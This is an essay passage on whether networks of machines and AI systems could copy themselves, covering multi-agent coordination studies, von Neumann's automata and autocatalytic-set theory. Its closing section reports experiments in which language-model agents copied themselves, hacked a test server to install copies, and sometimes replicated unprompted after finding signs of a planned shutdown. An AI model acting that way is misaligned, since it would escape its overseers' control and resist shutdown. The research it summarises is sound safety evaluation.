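A harder objection concerns problems that belong to no single module. Suppose the smelter changes its additives and leaves a trace of sulphur in the steel. The steel still meets its specification, so the machine shop makes pump bearings from it. Months later the bearings start to shed fine particles, and the chip plant produces faulty processors. Every upstream module reports normal operation. The chip plant's diagnostic system detects no fault in the plant's process, and retraining it on more chip data would not help.

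An engineer who understood the whole chain might suspect the steel. A monitoring module could be given data from all five plants, but if it had been trained only on past faults, it would have had no example of this one. Human organisations face the same difficulty, since no one person understands everything about how a large company makes its products. They get by with specifications, inspections, spare stock and meetings between departments. Narrow systems could probably take over the specifications and inspections. The meetings are harder to replace, because the people in them can work out that there is a problem nobody has a procedure for. Faults like the sulphur therefore seem difficult to handle without some general competence somewhere.

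Reliability would still depend heavily on checks, because small error rates compound over a long chain. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. A hundred steps that are each 99 per cent reliable all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If a check after each step catches and repairs nine failures in ten, the failure rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Even at this improved rate, a chain of ten thousand steps would finish without a failure only about once in 22,000 attempts.

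A moderate improvement in reliability at each step can look like a sudden change in what a system can finish, because the success rates of the steps multiply. If a project has twenty steps that all have to go right, a system that is 83 per cent reliable at each step completes about 2 per cent of such projects, and one that is 96 per cent reliable completes about 44 per cent.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a checker that is a copy of the model that did the work may have the same blind spots. Suppose it misses half of all failures for this reason and catches nine in ten of the rest. It then repairs only 45 per cent of failures, and the chance of completing the hundred steps falls from 90 per cent to about 58 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues list it as an advantage that agents can be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to pursue conflicting aims, but shared blind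 spots can make copies worse at catching each other's errors.

Shared faults can also concentrate failures in a few runs. In the extreme case, all hundred steps would fail together in the same 1 per cent of runs, and the other 99 per cent would be flawless. Spare machines would not help in the bad runs, because they would fail too. A mine with fifty excavators can cope when one stalls, but not when all fifty stall because they share a controller that cannot handle the clay they are digging.

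The calculation also treats one uncorrected failure as fatal. That assumption is too pessimistic for much of manufacturing, where a part that fails inspection wastes a little metal and time. It is more realistic for an undetected design error, since every plant built from that design would share it.

### What happens when models work in teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six sets of tasks were web research, financial analysis, office work, software repair, command-line work and planning in the video game Minecraft. The study compared a single agent with four team structures: agents that never communicate, agents that debate as equals, agents under an orchestrator,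 and a mixture of the last two. The single agent and each team had the same tools, instructions and total limit on reasoning steps, which team members shared.

On average, the teams did almost as well as the single agents, with a mean difference of −0.3 per cent, but the results varied greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, an orchestrated team raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. In the Minecraft planning task, every team did worse, and the success rate fell from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent when agents worked without communicating.

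The records of individual runs explain much of this. A financial question splits naturally, so one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. In the team, one agent handled the recipe and another the inventory, although both were already easy to see, and only the third did any necessary work. Kim and colleagues conclude that a team's value depends mainly on whether the task splits into parts that agents can work on separately.

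Production involves both parallel and sequential work. A mine and a machine shop can run independently for weeks if there is enough stock between them, but starting up a furnace or aligning a lithography machine is a sequence in which each step depends on the last. This suggests dividing an industrial system at its stockpiles and leaving each delicate sequence to one controller, which is roughly how factories already work.

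Errors can also spread between agents. Kim and colleagues report that teams without communication amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator to check results. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the rate of failed tasks, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of the single agent.

The same researchers derived a rule of thumb from their results: adding agents helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time, and hurts when it succeeds more often. The rule correctly predicted whether adding agents would help or hurt in 15 of 16 follow-up comparisons, though each used only 20 tasks. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations about airlines, shops and phone problems. Their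 team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the company database and an agent that advised on company policy, all running on the same model.

The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and industry that passed Yang and Shi's technical checks, and tied in the other. Its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average in their main analysis. In the two cases where the single agent scored clearly below 45 per cent, so that the rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. When they removed the limit on how much the team could write, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the typical number of tokens.

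A flaw in the design accounts for some of this. The orchestrator planned without seeing the exact definitions of the database tools, which only the database agent had. The orchestrator gave 2,744 orders to change a record, and the database agent carried out 680 exactly as written. About 13 per cent of the orders named a tool that did not exist, and the database agent refused or diverted 41 per cent. In a small trial where the orchestrator could see the definitions, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as written. Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with this change, so it is unclear how well a properly connected team would do. Their results still show how much damage a poor interface can cause between two copies of the same model. Five plants with separately developed AI systems would have many more interfaces.

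A team that includes an expert does not necessarily use the expert's knowledge. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four language models without assigned roles discuss questions for four rounds and then take a majority vote. On five sets of difficult questions, the teams scored between 6.3 and 41.1 per cent below their best member in relative terms. Telling them who the expert was did not close the gap, although human teams usually match their expert in that situation. The models tended to compromise between expert and non-expert opinions, and larger teams did this more. Because of this tendency, a member instructed to sabotage the team did little harm.

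In a group of industrial modules, if the smelter's system detects that a batch of steel is brittle, the other modules shouldn't be able to outvote it. Fixed authority over particular decisions would prevent this, but something has to assign that authority correctly, including for decisions that involve more than one module.

### Coordinators that learn their job

The best evidence in favour of composition is that training can improve coordination itself. In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model, with about 0.6 billion parameters, to coordinate seven larger ones. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the researchers adjusted fewer than 20,000 of them. On each turn, the coordinator picks one of the larger models to plan (the "thinker"), carry out a step (the "worker") or check the answer so far (the "verifier"). The process ends when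 a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

The combined system beat each of its seven member models on four benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and programming. It also beat them on four benchmarks it had not been trained on, and the individual models did not catch up when they were allowed more output. Xu and colleagues conclude that a coordinator need not be as capable as the models it coordinates. Their coordinator only chooses a model and a role, and writes no instructions of its own.

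Two other experiments found an advantage for learned coordination. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) combined three models of 8 billion parameters each. After one round of training, the group scored 61.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while its best member scored 78.2 per cent alone. After five rounds, the group scored 82.7 per cent. On a programming test it scored 88.4 per cent, against 72.4 per cent for the best member. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) replaced the central coordinator with agents that learned to bid for tasks. In a game where they had to craft an iron pickaxe, they earned an average reward of 41.5, against 25.4 for the next-best method of coordination. The experiment compared only methods of coordination, so it doesn't show that the group beat a single agent.

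Trained orchestration has since become a commercial product. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* introduces a language model that answers simple requests itself and selects a group of other companies' models to handle harder ones. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* (2026) compares the scores of Fugu Ultra, the stronger version, with those of three models it can call.

| Benchmark | Fugu Ultra | Best of the three models |
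|---|---|---|
| SWE Bench Pro (software repair) | 73.7 | 69.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.2 | 88.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Long-Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.3 |

The gains from orchestration are mostly modest and disappear on some tasks. Some early users praised the code reviews from Sakana AI's system, but others found it very slow and thought it wrote worse programs than a single leading model. Sakana AI says orchestration helps most with long, messy projects, which a benchmark of short questions may test poorly.

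All of these team experiments used broadly capable language models as workers. They bear on the loose reading, in which general models handle planning and unexpected problems, but none tests whether purely narrow systems could do so together. The coordinator in *TRINITY* comes closest to a narrow component, because it performs only one kind of task. But when a problem needs a plan, it assigns the planning to a model such as GPT-5. If *TRINITY*'s seven workers were replaced with a chess program, a furnace controller and a weld inspector, nothing in the system could plan anything outside those jobs.

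On the loose reading, composition looks plausible and has been partly demonstrated for work on a computer. A well-coordinated group of models can do better than any of its members, though a single model is often just as good and cheaper. On the strict reading, the evidence is still mainly the success of narrow controllers inside factories that people designed. Those controllers show that narrow systems can do a great deal of production once someone has anticipated the situations they will meet. Nobody has yet shown a collection of them handling a situation that its designers did not anticipate, such as the sulphur in the steel.

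## What a machine, or a group of machines, needs in order to copy itself

Even if the five plants coordinated perfectly, an old objection to self-copying machines would still apply. A lathe is more complicated than the bolts it cuts, and a car factory is more complicated than a car. If machines could make only things simpler than themselves, each generation of plants would be cruder than the last, and the copying would soon stop. John von Neumann worked out how a machine with a supply of ready-made parts could avoid this decline. A later theory, from research on the origin of life, fits the five plants better because it covers groups of processes in which no member can copy itself.

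### Von Neumann's scheme

*Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), completed by Arthur Burks after von Neumann's death, describes an imagined machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. In June 1948 von Neumann listed eight kinds of part. Four handle signals, and the others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a device that welds parts together and a device that cuts them apart. The machine catches whatever drifts against it, tests it and joins the useful parts together. It can recognise a girder, for example, because girders carry no signals.

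The machine has three units. A constructor reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes. A copier duplicates descriptions, and a controller switches the constructor and copier on and off in the right order. The machine also carries a description of all three units, encoded as a long chain of girders with side pieces that stand for ones and zeros.

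Let *M* be the three units together and φ(*M*) their description. Reproduction then goes as follows.

1. The controller starts the copier, which turns φ(*M*) into two copies.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which reads one copy and builds a second *M*, destroying that copy in the process.
3. The controller ties the remaining copy to the new *M* and cuts the pair loose.

The new machine has everything it needs to repeat the process, but the old one can't reproduce again because it has lost its description. Burks points out that if the copier makes three copies of the description, parent and offspring each end up with one and both can continue.

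The scheme uses the description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, much as a photocopier can reproduce a page in any language. This avoids an infinite regress. If a plan had to show everything the new machine will carry, it would have to include a picture of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on, as Walker and Davies (2012) explain in *The Algorithmic Origins of Life*. φ(*M*) only has to show *M*, because the copier gives the new machine its description.

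A later version of the scheme, on a grid of square cells, shows the same problem in terms of size. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its neighbours. A ten-by-ten machine has 100 cells, but a description that lists the state of every cell, along with the machine's size and position, takes at least 212, so it can't fit inside the machine. But a copier of fixed size can copy a description of any length, and von Neumann considered this the decisive step.

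Without a copier for its description, a machine cannot keep replicating. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) considers a constructor that has a description of itself but does not copy it. The constructor builds one more constructor, which has no description and so cannot build another.

Von Neumann also considered a machine shop that would examine any object, list its parts and build a duplicate. He preferred copying from a description for two reasons. A machine's parts connect in all directions, which makes it hard to keep track of which are already listed, whereas a description is a single line. Examining a working machine also means prodding each part to see how it responds, which can set off other parts and change the machine, while a description stays the same as the copier reads it. For the five plants, the description would consist of drawings, parts lists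 and control programs.

None of the three units can reproduce itself, although the combination can. Von Neumann pointed this out himself, and it is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that specialised machines could copy themselves as a group. His controller is also about as narrow as a component can be, since it only triggers the other two units in a fixed order, attaches the description to the new machine and releases them together. In principle, then, self-copying machinery doesn't need general competence in any component. But in von Neumann's container every part meets its specification and every weld holds, so the machines never have to deal with unexpected problems such as sulphur in the steel.

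### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann used the scheme to resolve an apparent conflict between living things and machines. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over many generations, more complicated ones. Machine tools seem able to make only simpler things, since a machine that makes another must apparently contain a full plan of it as well as the means to carry out the plan. He concluded that there is a minimum level of complexity above which machines can build others at least as complicated as themselves, and below which they can build only simpler ones. He guessed that this minimum would be in the millions of simple parts like his girders and muscles.

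Von Neumann didn't prove this, and he admitted that he had no proper definition of complexity. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that one could now define the threshold as the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine. But this would probably give a much lower threshold than von Neumann had in mind, because simple copying doesn't require a constructor that can build any machine. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits Christopher Langton with showing this for patterns on a grid. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann knew that a simpler design could copy itself, but he was looking for the simplest machine that could evolve.

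His figure of millions is therefore little help in estimating how large a self-copying industry would have to be. The five plants need to build only the few thousand kinds of machine they contain, not every possible machine, and how hard that is depends on materials and tolerances that his theory leaves out.

### What the scheme assumes

Von Neumann showed that self-copying involves no contradiction. *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, gives the size of his grid-based machine and its description as about 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the 1950s. Pesavento produced the first working computer version, with some simplifications, about forty years after von Neumann designed the machine.

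The largest assumption is the supply of parts. Von Neumann acknowledged that by starting from ready-made parts he had left out half of the problem, possibly "the more important half". He also warned that the choice of parts can make the problem trivial, as it would if the elementary parts were whole living organisms. If trucks delivered finished motors, bearings and processors to the five plants, the assembly hall could build a second assembly hall without the other four plants, but it could make nothing from ore.

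In Scientific American, the mathematician Edward Moore (1956) proposed an "artificial living plant" that would not need ready-made parts. It would extract raw materials from air, water and soil, refine them using energy from sunlight, manufacture parts from them, and then assemble the parts as von Neumann's machine does. He suggested building the first one on the seashore, because the air and sea water there would supply many of the elements. Four of the five plants do work that Moore added, and only the assembly hall corresponds to von Neumann's constructor.

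Von Neumann also left fuel and energy out of his first design, though he considered adding a battery as a part. Taylor and Dorin add that the design cannot maintain itself, so outside damage could easily stop it. These omissions matter little for a proof that self-copying is logically possible, but a factory without enough energy or repairs may break down before it finishes a copy.

### Copying with help from the surroundings

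A machine at the opposite extreme from Moore's plant relies on its surroundings for nearly everything. The geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger built one in 1957 from two shapes of block, A and B, cut from plywood or vulcanite, a hard rubber. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the blocks sit on a track where they can slide but can't pass each other. Shaking the track makes single blocks bump together without joining. But if someone first adds a linked pair AB, its collisions with single blocks cause more AB pairs to form. A BA pair likewise produces more BA pairs.

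Lionel Penrose (1959), in *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself*, remarked that people might class a machine that builds itself with perpetual motion. The blocks don't require perpetual motion, because a person supplies the energy by shaking them. The Penroses also set rules to exclude ordinary chain reactions. The structure must assemble itself from simpler units, and those units must be capable of forming more than one design but form only that of the original structure, or seed. The blocks meet these rules with two pieces per machine, compared with von Neumann's millions, because the Penroses did nearly all the difficult work in designing the blocks' shapes, and the machine doesn't have to make the blocks.

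No sharp line separates machines that copy themselves from machines that their surroundings copy. *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (Adams and Lipson, 2009) therefore treats self-replication as a matter of degree, and as a property of a system and its surroundings together. Snowshoe hares reproduce well in a northern forest, badly in a desert and not at all in space. A virus is a more trivial replicator than a cell because it needs a living cell to copy itself, while a cell needs only raw materials and energy.

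Their measure compares two futures:

self-replicability = log (*P*₁ / *P*₀)

*P*₁ is the share of the surroundings that resembles the system, added up over time, if one copy is there at the start. *P*₀ is the same total if the surroundings start without a copy but are otherwise as similar as possible. The score is the value the logarithm approaches as the period gets longer. It is zero if the first copy makes no difference and negative if the first copy makes later ones rarer.

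Adams and Lipson apply this to crystals growing in a solution, where crystals can also form without a seed. If the chance of one forming this way is 10 per cent in each unit of time, the score is 2.35. The score uses a natural logarithm, so 2.35 means that adding a seed leads to about 10.5 times as much crystal over time. If the chance is 99.9 per cent, the score falls to 0.13, because a crystal would almost certainly have formed soon without the seed.

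For Penrose's blocks the score is infinite, because no pair forms without a seed and *P*₀ is therefore zero. Adams and Lipson also simulated blocks with slightly rounded edges, which had a 1 per cent chance of joining by accident at each collision. The score then lay between 0 and log 2, or about 0.69, depending on where in the row the seed started. Accidental pairs are equally likely to be of either type, so about half would match the seed anyway. A seed can therefore at most double the number of matching pairs, which limits the score to log 2.

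The measure works poorly for manufactured things. Five plants that built another five would score infinity, since plants don't appear in a wilderness by accident, but so would a statue that lasted for ever and never made anything. The framework also allows a more useful comparison, between the same system in two surroundings. If the five plants and their descendants accumulated eight times as many years of operation with regular deliveries of chips as without them, their scores would differ by log 8, or about 2.1. This difference would show how much of their growth depended on the deliveries.

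The framework also deliberately leaves out who controls the copying. If a robot builds copies from parts that arrive at a fixed spot, its score is the same whether a machine or a person puts them there. Adams and Lipson contrast this with a measure by Lee and Chirikjian, which is based on the complexity of a robot's active parts and their connections. Lee and Chirikjian call a system "replicating", but not "self-replicating", if an outside agent controls any of the process. Their distinction matters more for whether machinery could do without people. An industry with ten million workers could score very well on Adams and Lipson's measure if the workers counted as part of the surroundings.

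### Groups that produce themselves

Copying can also be indirect. Adams and Lipson imagine three types of robot. A type 1 robot builds two type 2 robots and converts one of them into a type 3 robot, which then converts the other into a type 1 robot. There are now two type 1 robots, although no robot has built another of its own type.

Von Neumann's scheme is less flexible than this, because its constructor can build every other unit. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017), a review of how bacteria grow, describes the scheme as a factory containing one machine that can build every machine in the factory, including itself, if all the materials are available. Real industry has no such machine, so the whole network would have to do any self-copying.

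Stuart Kauffman proposed in 1971 that life might have begun with a chemical network of this kind, called an autocatalytic set, which is a group of reactions that together produce the catalysts they need. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up. Machines play much the same role in a factory, since a lathe helps make a gear but doesn't become part of it.

Mike Steel and Wim Hordijk turned Kauffman's idea into a mathematical definition. Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, states it for chemical reactions, but it carries over to production. A system consists of four things:

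- *X*, all the kinds of item in the system;
- *R*, the processes, each of which turns certain inputs into certain outputs;
- *C*, a list of pairs (*x*, *r*), each meaning that item *x* can enable process *r*;
- *F*, the items that the surroundings supply, which chemists call the food set.

For any group of processes *R*′, the closure of *F* contains the supplied items and everything the group could make from them, step by step, if no process needed an enabling item. The group *R*′ is an autocatalytic set if every process *r* in it meets two conditions:

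1. all the inputs of *r* are in the closure;
2. at least one item that enables *r* is in the closure.

Hordijk calls such a group a RAF set, for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated". For the five plants, the first condition means that everything they use must come from the ground or from other plants in the group, and the second means that the group must be able to make the machines it runs on. The two conditions specify what closure requires, but not how much of anything the group can make.

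A simple algorithm finds these sets. It starts with all the processes and works out the closure of the supplied items. It then deletes every process that lacks an input or has no enabling item in the closure. The deleted processes may have supplied others, so it works out the closure again for those that remain and repeats the deletion until no more processes need to be deleted. *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (2012) explains that whatever remains is the largest autocatalytic set in the system. If nothing remains, the system contains no autocatalytic set. The algorithm is fast enough to run on networks with thousands of processes.

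### The algorithm applied to the five plants

The five plants contain six processes if the assembly hall has one line for furnaces and another for other machines. This example assumes that furnaces contain no chips and that the hall can also build the chip plant's equipment. The supplied items are the ore and quartz in the ground.

| Process | Inputs | Outputs | Enabling machines |
|---|---|---|---|
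| Mine | Ore and quartz in the ground | Dug ore and quartz | Excavators |
| Smelter | Dug ore and quartz | Metal, silicon | Furnaces |
| Machine shop | Metal | Mechanical parts | Lathes |
| Chip plant | Silicon | Chips | Chip-making machines |
| Assembly hall, furnace line | Mechanical parts | Furnaces | Robots |
| Assembly hall, main line | Mechanical parts, chips | Excavators, lathes, chip-making machines, robots | Robots |

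When all six processes run, the closure contains every item in the table. Each process has the inputs and machines it needs, so the algorithm deletes nothing and the five plants form an autocatalytic set.

Now suppose the owners close the chip plant and buy chips instead. Chips move to the supplied list, and the closure still contains excavators, furnaces, lathes and robots. The other five processes all pass, so they also form an autocatalytic set, but only while an outside plant supplies the chips.

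If the owners close the chip plant and buy nothing, the calculation takes two rounds of deletion. In the first round, the closure contains dug ore and quartz, metal, silicon, mechanical parts and furnaces. Without chips, the main assembly line lacks an input, and nothing else can make excavators, lathes or robots. The algorithm therefore deletes the main line, the mine, the machine shop and the furnace line. The smelter stays for this round because its ore and furnaces are in the closure. In the second round, the smelter has no ore because the mine is gone, so the algorithm deletes it too, leaving nothing.

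Removing any of the other processes gives the same result, because each one in this small example is the only source of something essential. Larger sets can be more robust. *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman, 2012) shows how an autocatalytic set can be divided into smaller ones, some of which may survive when part of the larger set fails. In this example, a second, independent source of chips would save the plants.

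The algorithm can treat human labour as it treats chips. Suppose the main assembly line needs a few hours of an electrician's work for each batch of robots. Every process passes if electricians are on the supplied list, but if they are not, the main line lacks an input and the algorithm removes all six processes, as it did without chips. One could test a plan for a fully automated industry by taking people off the supplied list and running the algorithm again. The hard part would be listing all the work that people do, since planners can easily forget an occasional repair job.

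Small omissions elsewhere matter just as much. *Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network* (2013) gives examples of sets that fail because a reaction has no catalyst, because its catalyst comes only from outside the set, or because an input is missing. A mine might need a repair that no existing robot can do, a drill bit that only a foreign firm makes, or rubber for its conveyor belt. Any one of these gaps would remove the mine from the table, and then everything else in it.

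### Starting up and keeping up

A group that can sustain itself can't necessarily start from raw materials. The mine needs excavators, but the assembly hall builds excavators from metal made with the mine's ore. Hordijk defines a stricter kind of set that avoids this problem. Its processes must be able to run in an order where each one's inputs, and an item that enables it, are either on the supplied list or made by earlier processes. The five plants fail this test at the first step, because nothing on the supplied list enables any of the six processes.

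In chemistry, a reaction can often happen slowly without its catalyst, so a set of reactions that catalyze one another can start by chance after a wait. Human industry began in a similar way, with people digging ore with simple tools long before there were excavators. But quartz doesn't turn into processors on its own, even slowly, so an automated industry would need to get its first set of machines from the existing human one. This is a weak obstacle for arguments about AI, because firms are already buying machines from that industry.

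The theory has larger gaps in describing how the plants keep running. It has no quantities, so a mine passes the test whether it produces one gram of ore a year or a million tonnes. It also doesn't account for wear, so a set of plants could pass and still shrink. *Tractable models of self-sustaining autocatalytic networks* (Steel and Hordijk, 2018) adds reaction rates to the theory, which is a step towards dealing with this. Von Neumann's scheme also leaves out rates of wear, so neither theory can establish net growth.

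The requirement for only "at least one" enabling item also suits chemistry better than manufacturing. One catalyst may be enough for a reaction, but a chip plant needs hundreds of different machines at the same time, and the algorithm would accept a plant that had only a pump. A modeller can fix this by treating the complete set of machines as a single item and adding a process that assembles it. The plant then passes only if the group can make every machine in the set.

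### Whether self-producing groups arise without a plan

The arguments about automated economies assume that firms could create a self-producing system by accident. In *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, Hordijk and Kauffman (2022) tested a related idea. They simulated an economy in which inventions appear at random and checked whether the inventions form an autocatalytic set.

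Each simulation begins with ten basic goods. At every step, any combination of up to four existing goods has a small chance of becoming a new good. The chance is 0.01ⁱ for a combination of *i* goods, so it is 1 per cent for changing a single good and 0.01 per cent for combining two. If *N* is the number of goods, the expected number after one more step is

*N* + Σ 0.01ⁱ × (number of ways to choose *i* goods from *N*), with *i* from 1 to 4.

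Growth is slow at first because there are few goods to combine. With 10 goods, a new one appears about every ten steps, while with 400 goods about 33 appear in a single step. Each good has one production process, whose inputs are the goods combined to invent it. Any good also has a small fixed probability, *p*, of enabling any given process, as hammers and computers enable production in a real economy. The simulation stops once there are at least 1,000 goods, and the deletion algorithm then searches for an autocatalytic set.

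Hordijk and Kauffman ran the simulation 1,000 times at each of 16 values of *p*. They almost never found an autocatalytic set when *p* was below 0.003, and almost always found one when it was above 0.006. The odds were about even at 0.0044. The simulated economies ended with about 1,250 goods on average, so at *p* = 0.0044 each good enabled about 5.5 production processes. In an earlier model of chemistry, the odds were even when each molecule catalysed only one or two reactions.

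When the sets appeared, they were usually very large. At even odds, about a third of all runs produced a set containing nearly every process in the economy. In one run with *p* at 0.01, no set existed until the economy reached 405 goods, when a set of 337 processes appeared in a single step. A few steps later it included nearly all of the 1,144 goods.

A rough calculation suggests why. At even odds, the chance that a process has no enabling good at all is (1 − 0.0044)¹²⁵⁰, or about 0.4 per cent, so roughly 5 processes out of 1,250 have none. Little else depends on these processes if they make recent inventions, but if one makes an early invention, its loss can spread through everything built from it. Similarly, when Hordijk and Kauffman removed processes one at a time from the large set, most removals had little effect, but a few destroyed almost the whole set.

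They also looked for self-sustaining sets that would fail if they lost any one process, this time without letting the ten basic goods enable anything. In one economy with an autocatalytic set of 1,101 processes, they sampled 100 of these smaller sets. Each had between about 360 and 470 processes, or roughly 33 to 43 per cent of the full set, and any two shared about 80 per cent of their processes on average.

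Hordijk and Kauffman conclude that their results strongly support the view of the economy as an autocatalytic set. But the fact that the world economy makes all its own equipment was already better evidence for this. Their model adds an account of how such sets might appear and how large they might be, though several of its assumptions limit how far this applies to real industry.

The model understates the need for tools, because it requires only one enabling good for each process. If every process needed three different kinds of tool, each as easy to find as the one in the model, about 15 of the 1,250 processes would lack a tool instead of 5. Each good would then have to enable more processes to give even odds. The model is also too strict in allowing only one way to make each good, since a real factory can often replace a copper wire with an aluminium one. Hordijk and Kauffman mention other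 variations, such as a few goods enabling many processes while most enable none, and expect broadly similar results.

The model's most important omission for the question of automation is labour. No process in the model needs a worker, so the simulated economies are fully automated from the start. An industry could have the same network of goods and still need people at every step. The model therefore supports the idea that closure can arise without a plan, but not that full automation can.

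The sizes also come from random invention. Engineers who wanted a small self-copying industry could choose simple materials and avoid designs that need rare tools, so they might need far fewer than a third of the processes in an ordinary economy. Firms that automated only to save money would have no reason to make these choices, and would probably end up with a self-producing network about as large and varied as the economy they started from.

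## Programs and robots that have copied themselves so far

Von Neumann admitted that using ready-made parts removed half of the problem. Builders of working self-copiers since then have also used ready-made parts, ranging from plywood blocks to complete computers. A high success rate means little unless we also know what the experimenters supplied, what the system copied, whether anyone helped during the run, and whether the copies could copy themselves.

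### Copying onto a computer that people provide

Programs copied themselves long before any of them contained AI. A computer worm is a program that spreads across a network by exploiting security flaws and installing itself on each new machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, note that the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017. WannaCry carried a fixed set of attacks, so repairing the flaws it used was enough to stop it. It was a narrow program, so self-replication in software does not require general AI. Adding a language model gives a worm some ability to deal with computers that its author did not anticipate.

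A program built around a language model is harder to copy than an ordinary worm because a copy works only if three parts are all present and running. These are the model's weights, or parameters, which can fill many gigabytes; the software that runs the model; and a controlling program, often called a scaffold or harness, which turns the model's output into commands and feeds the results back to the model.

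In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told two AI systems to copy themselves on the computer they were already using. One ran on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and the other on Meta's Llama 3.1, in versions with about 70 billion parameters. The Qwen system produced a separate working copy in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five. The researchers supplied the computer, enough graphics processors for two copies and all the files, but nobody helped once a trial had begun.

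In three failed trials, the Llama system never made a workable plan. It sometimes failed to start a second model, or started a dummy program instead. In another failed run, a system tried to clear a suspected conflict between two programs by shutting down its own model, which ended the attempt. Pan and colleagues also told the systems to pass the instruction on to their copies, and both systems at least once produced a copy that made another copy.

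In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues then set 32 systems a harder task. Each had to use login details from the researchers to enter a container, a sealed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer. It then had to move its files there, install any missing software and start the copy. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two each succeeded in seven.

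One of the eleven used a 14-billion-parameter model that can run on a mid-range personal computer, and it succeeded in three of ten trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent. The pattern across models is more informative, with success rates rising alongside scores on a general test of ability (a correlation of 0.69). Copying oneself onto a waiting computer therefore looks like ordinary system administration, which models get better at as their general ability improves.

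In nearly all of these trials, someone had told the system to copy itself. In one situation from the 2025 experiments, a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people meant to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself without being told to. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, covers models released up to October 2025 and found no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The two findings may not conflict, since the Fudan researchers had built a situation in which surviving would help the system reach its goal.

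### Getting onto other computers

Outside a laboratory, a program would have to pay for computers or break into them. AISI's RepliBench benchmark tests the separate skills this would take, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of its 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on the same 11. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine it ran on.

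Testing the skills separately makes the whole task look easier than it is. If replication took four stages, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed only about 13 per cent of the time. AISI thought the models it had tested were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection.

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave models a single instruction to break into a server and install a working copy of themselves there. The researchers supplied the server, which had suitable processors, one simple security flaw and no defences. Some models refused the task in many runs, so the results depend on how one counts refusals.

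| Model doing the copying | Model it copied | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |

The rates that leave out refusals are the better measure of what the models can do, and they have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of its runs, and Opus 4.6 followed nine months later.

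However, the highest figure in the table, 81 per cent, is not a rate of self-replication. Claude and GPT models cannot reach their own weights, which stay on their developers' computers, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead. The Qwen model was weaker than the models that installed it, which is the kind of decline von Neumann wanted to rule out, and there is no reason to expect it to succeed as often in its turn.

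The Qwen models copied themselves, and Air and colleagues tested whether the copies could do the same. With the larger Qwen model, the first copy succeeded in 19 per cent of runs, the second in 9 per cent and the third in 6 per cent. The researchers saved each successful copy and started many new runs from it, so each rate applies to one stage alone. At these rates, a chain of all three stages without a restart would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

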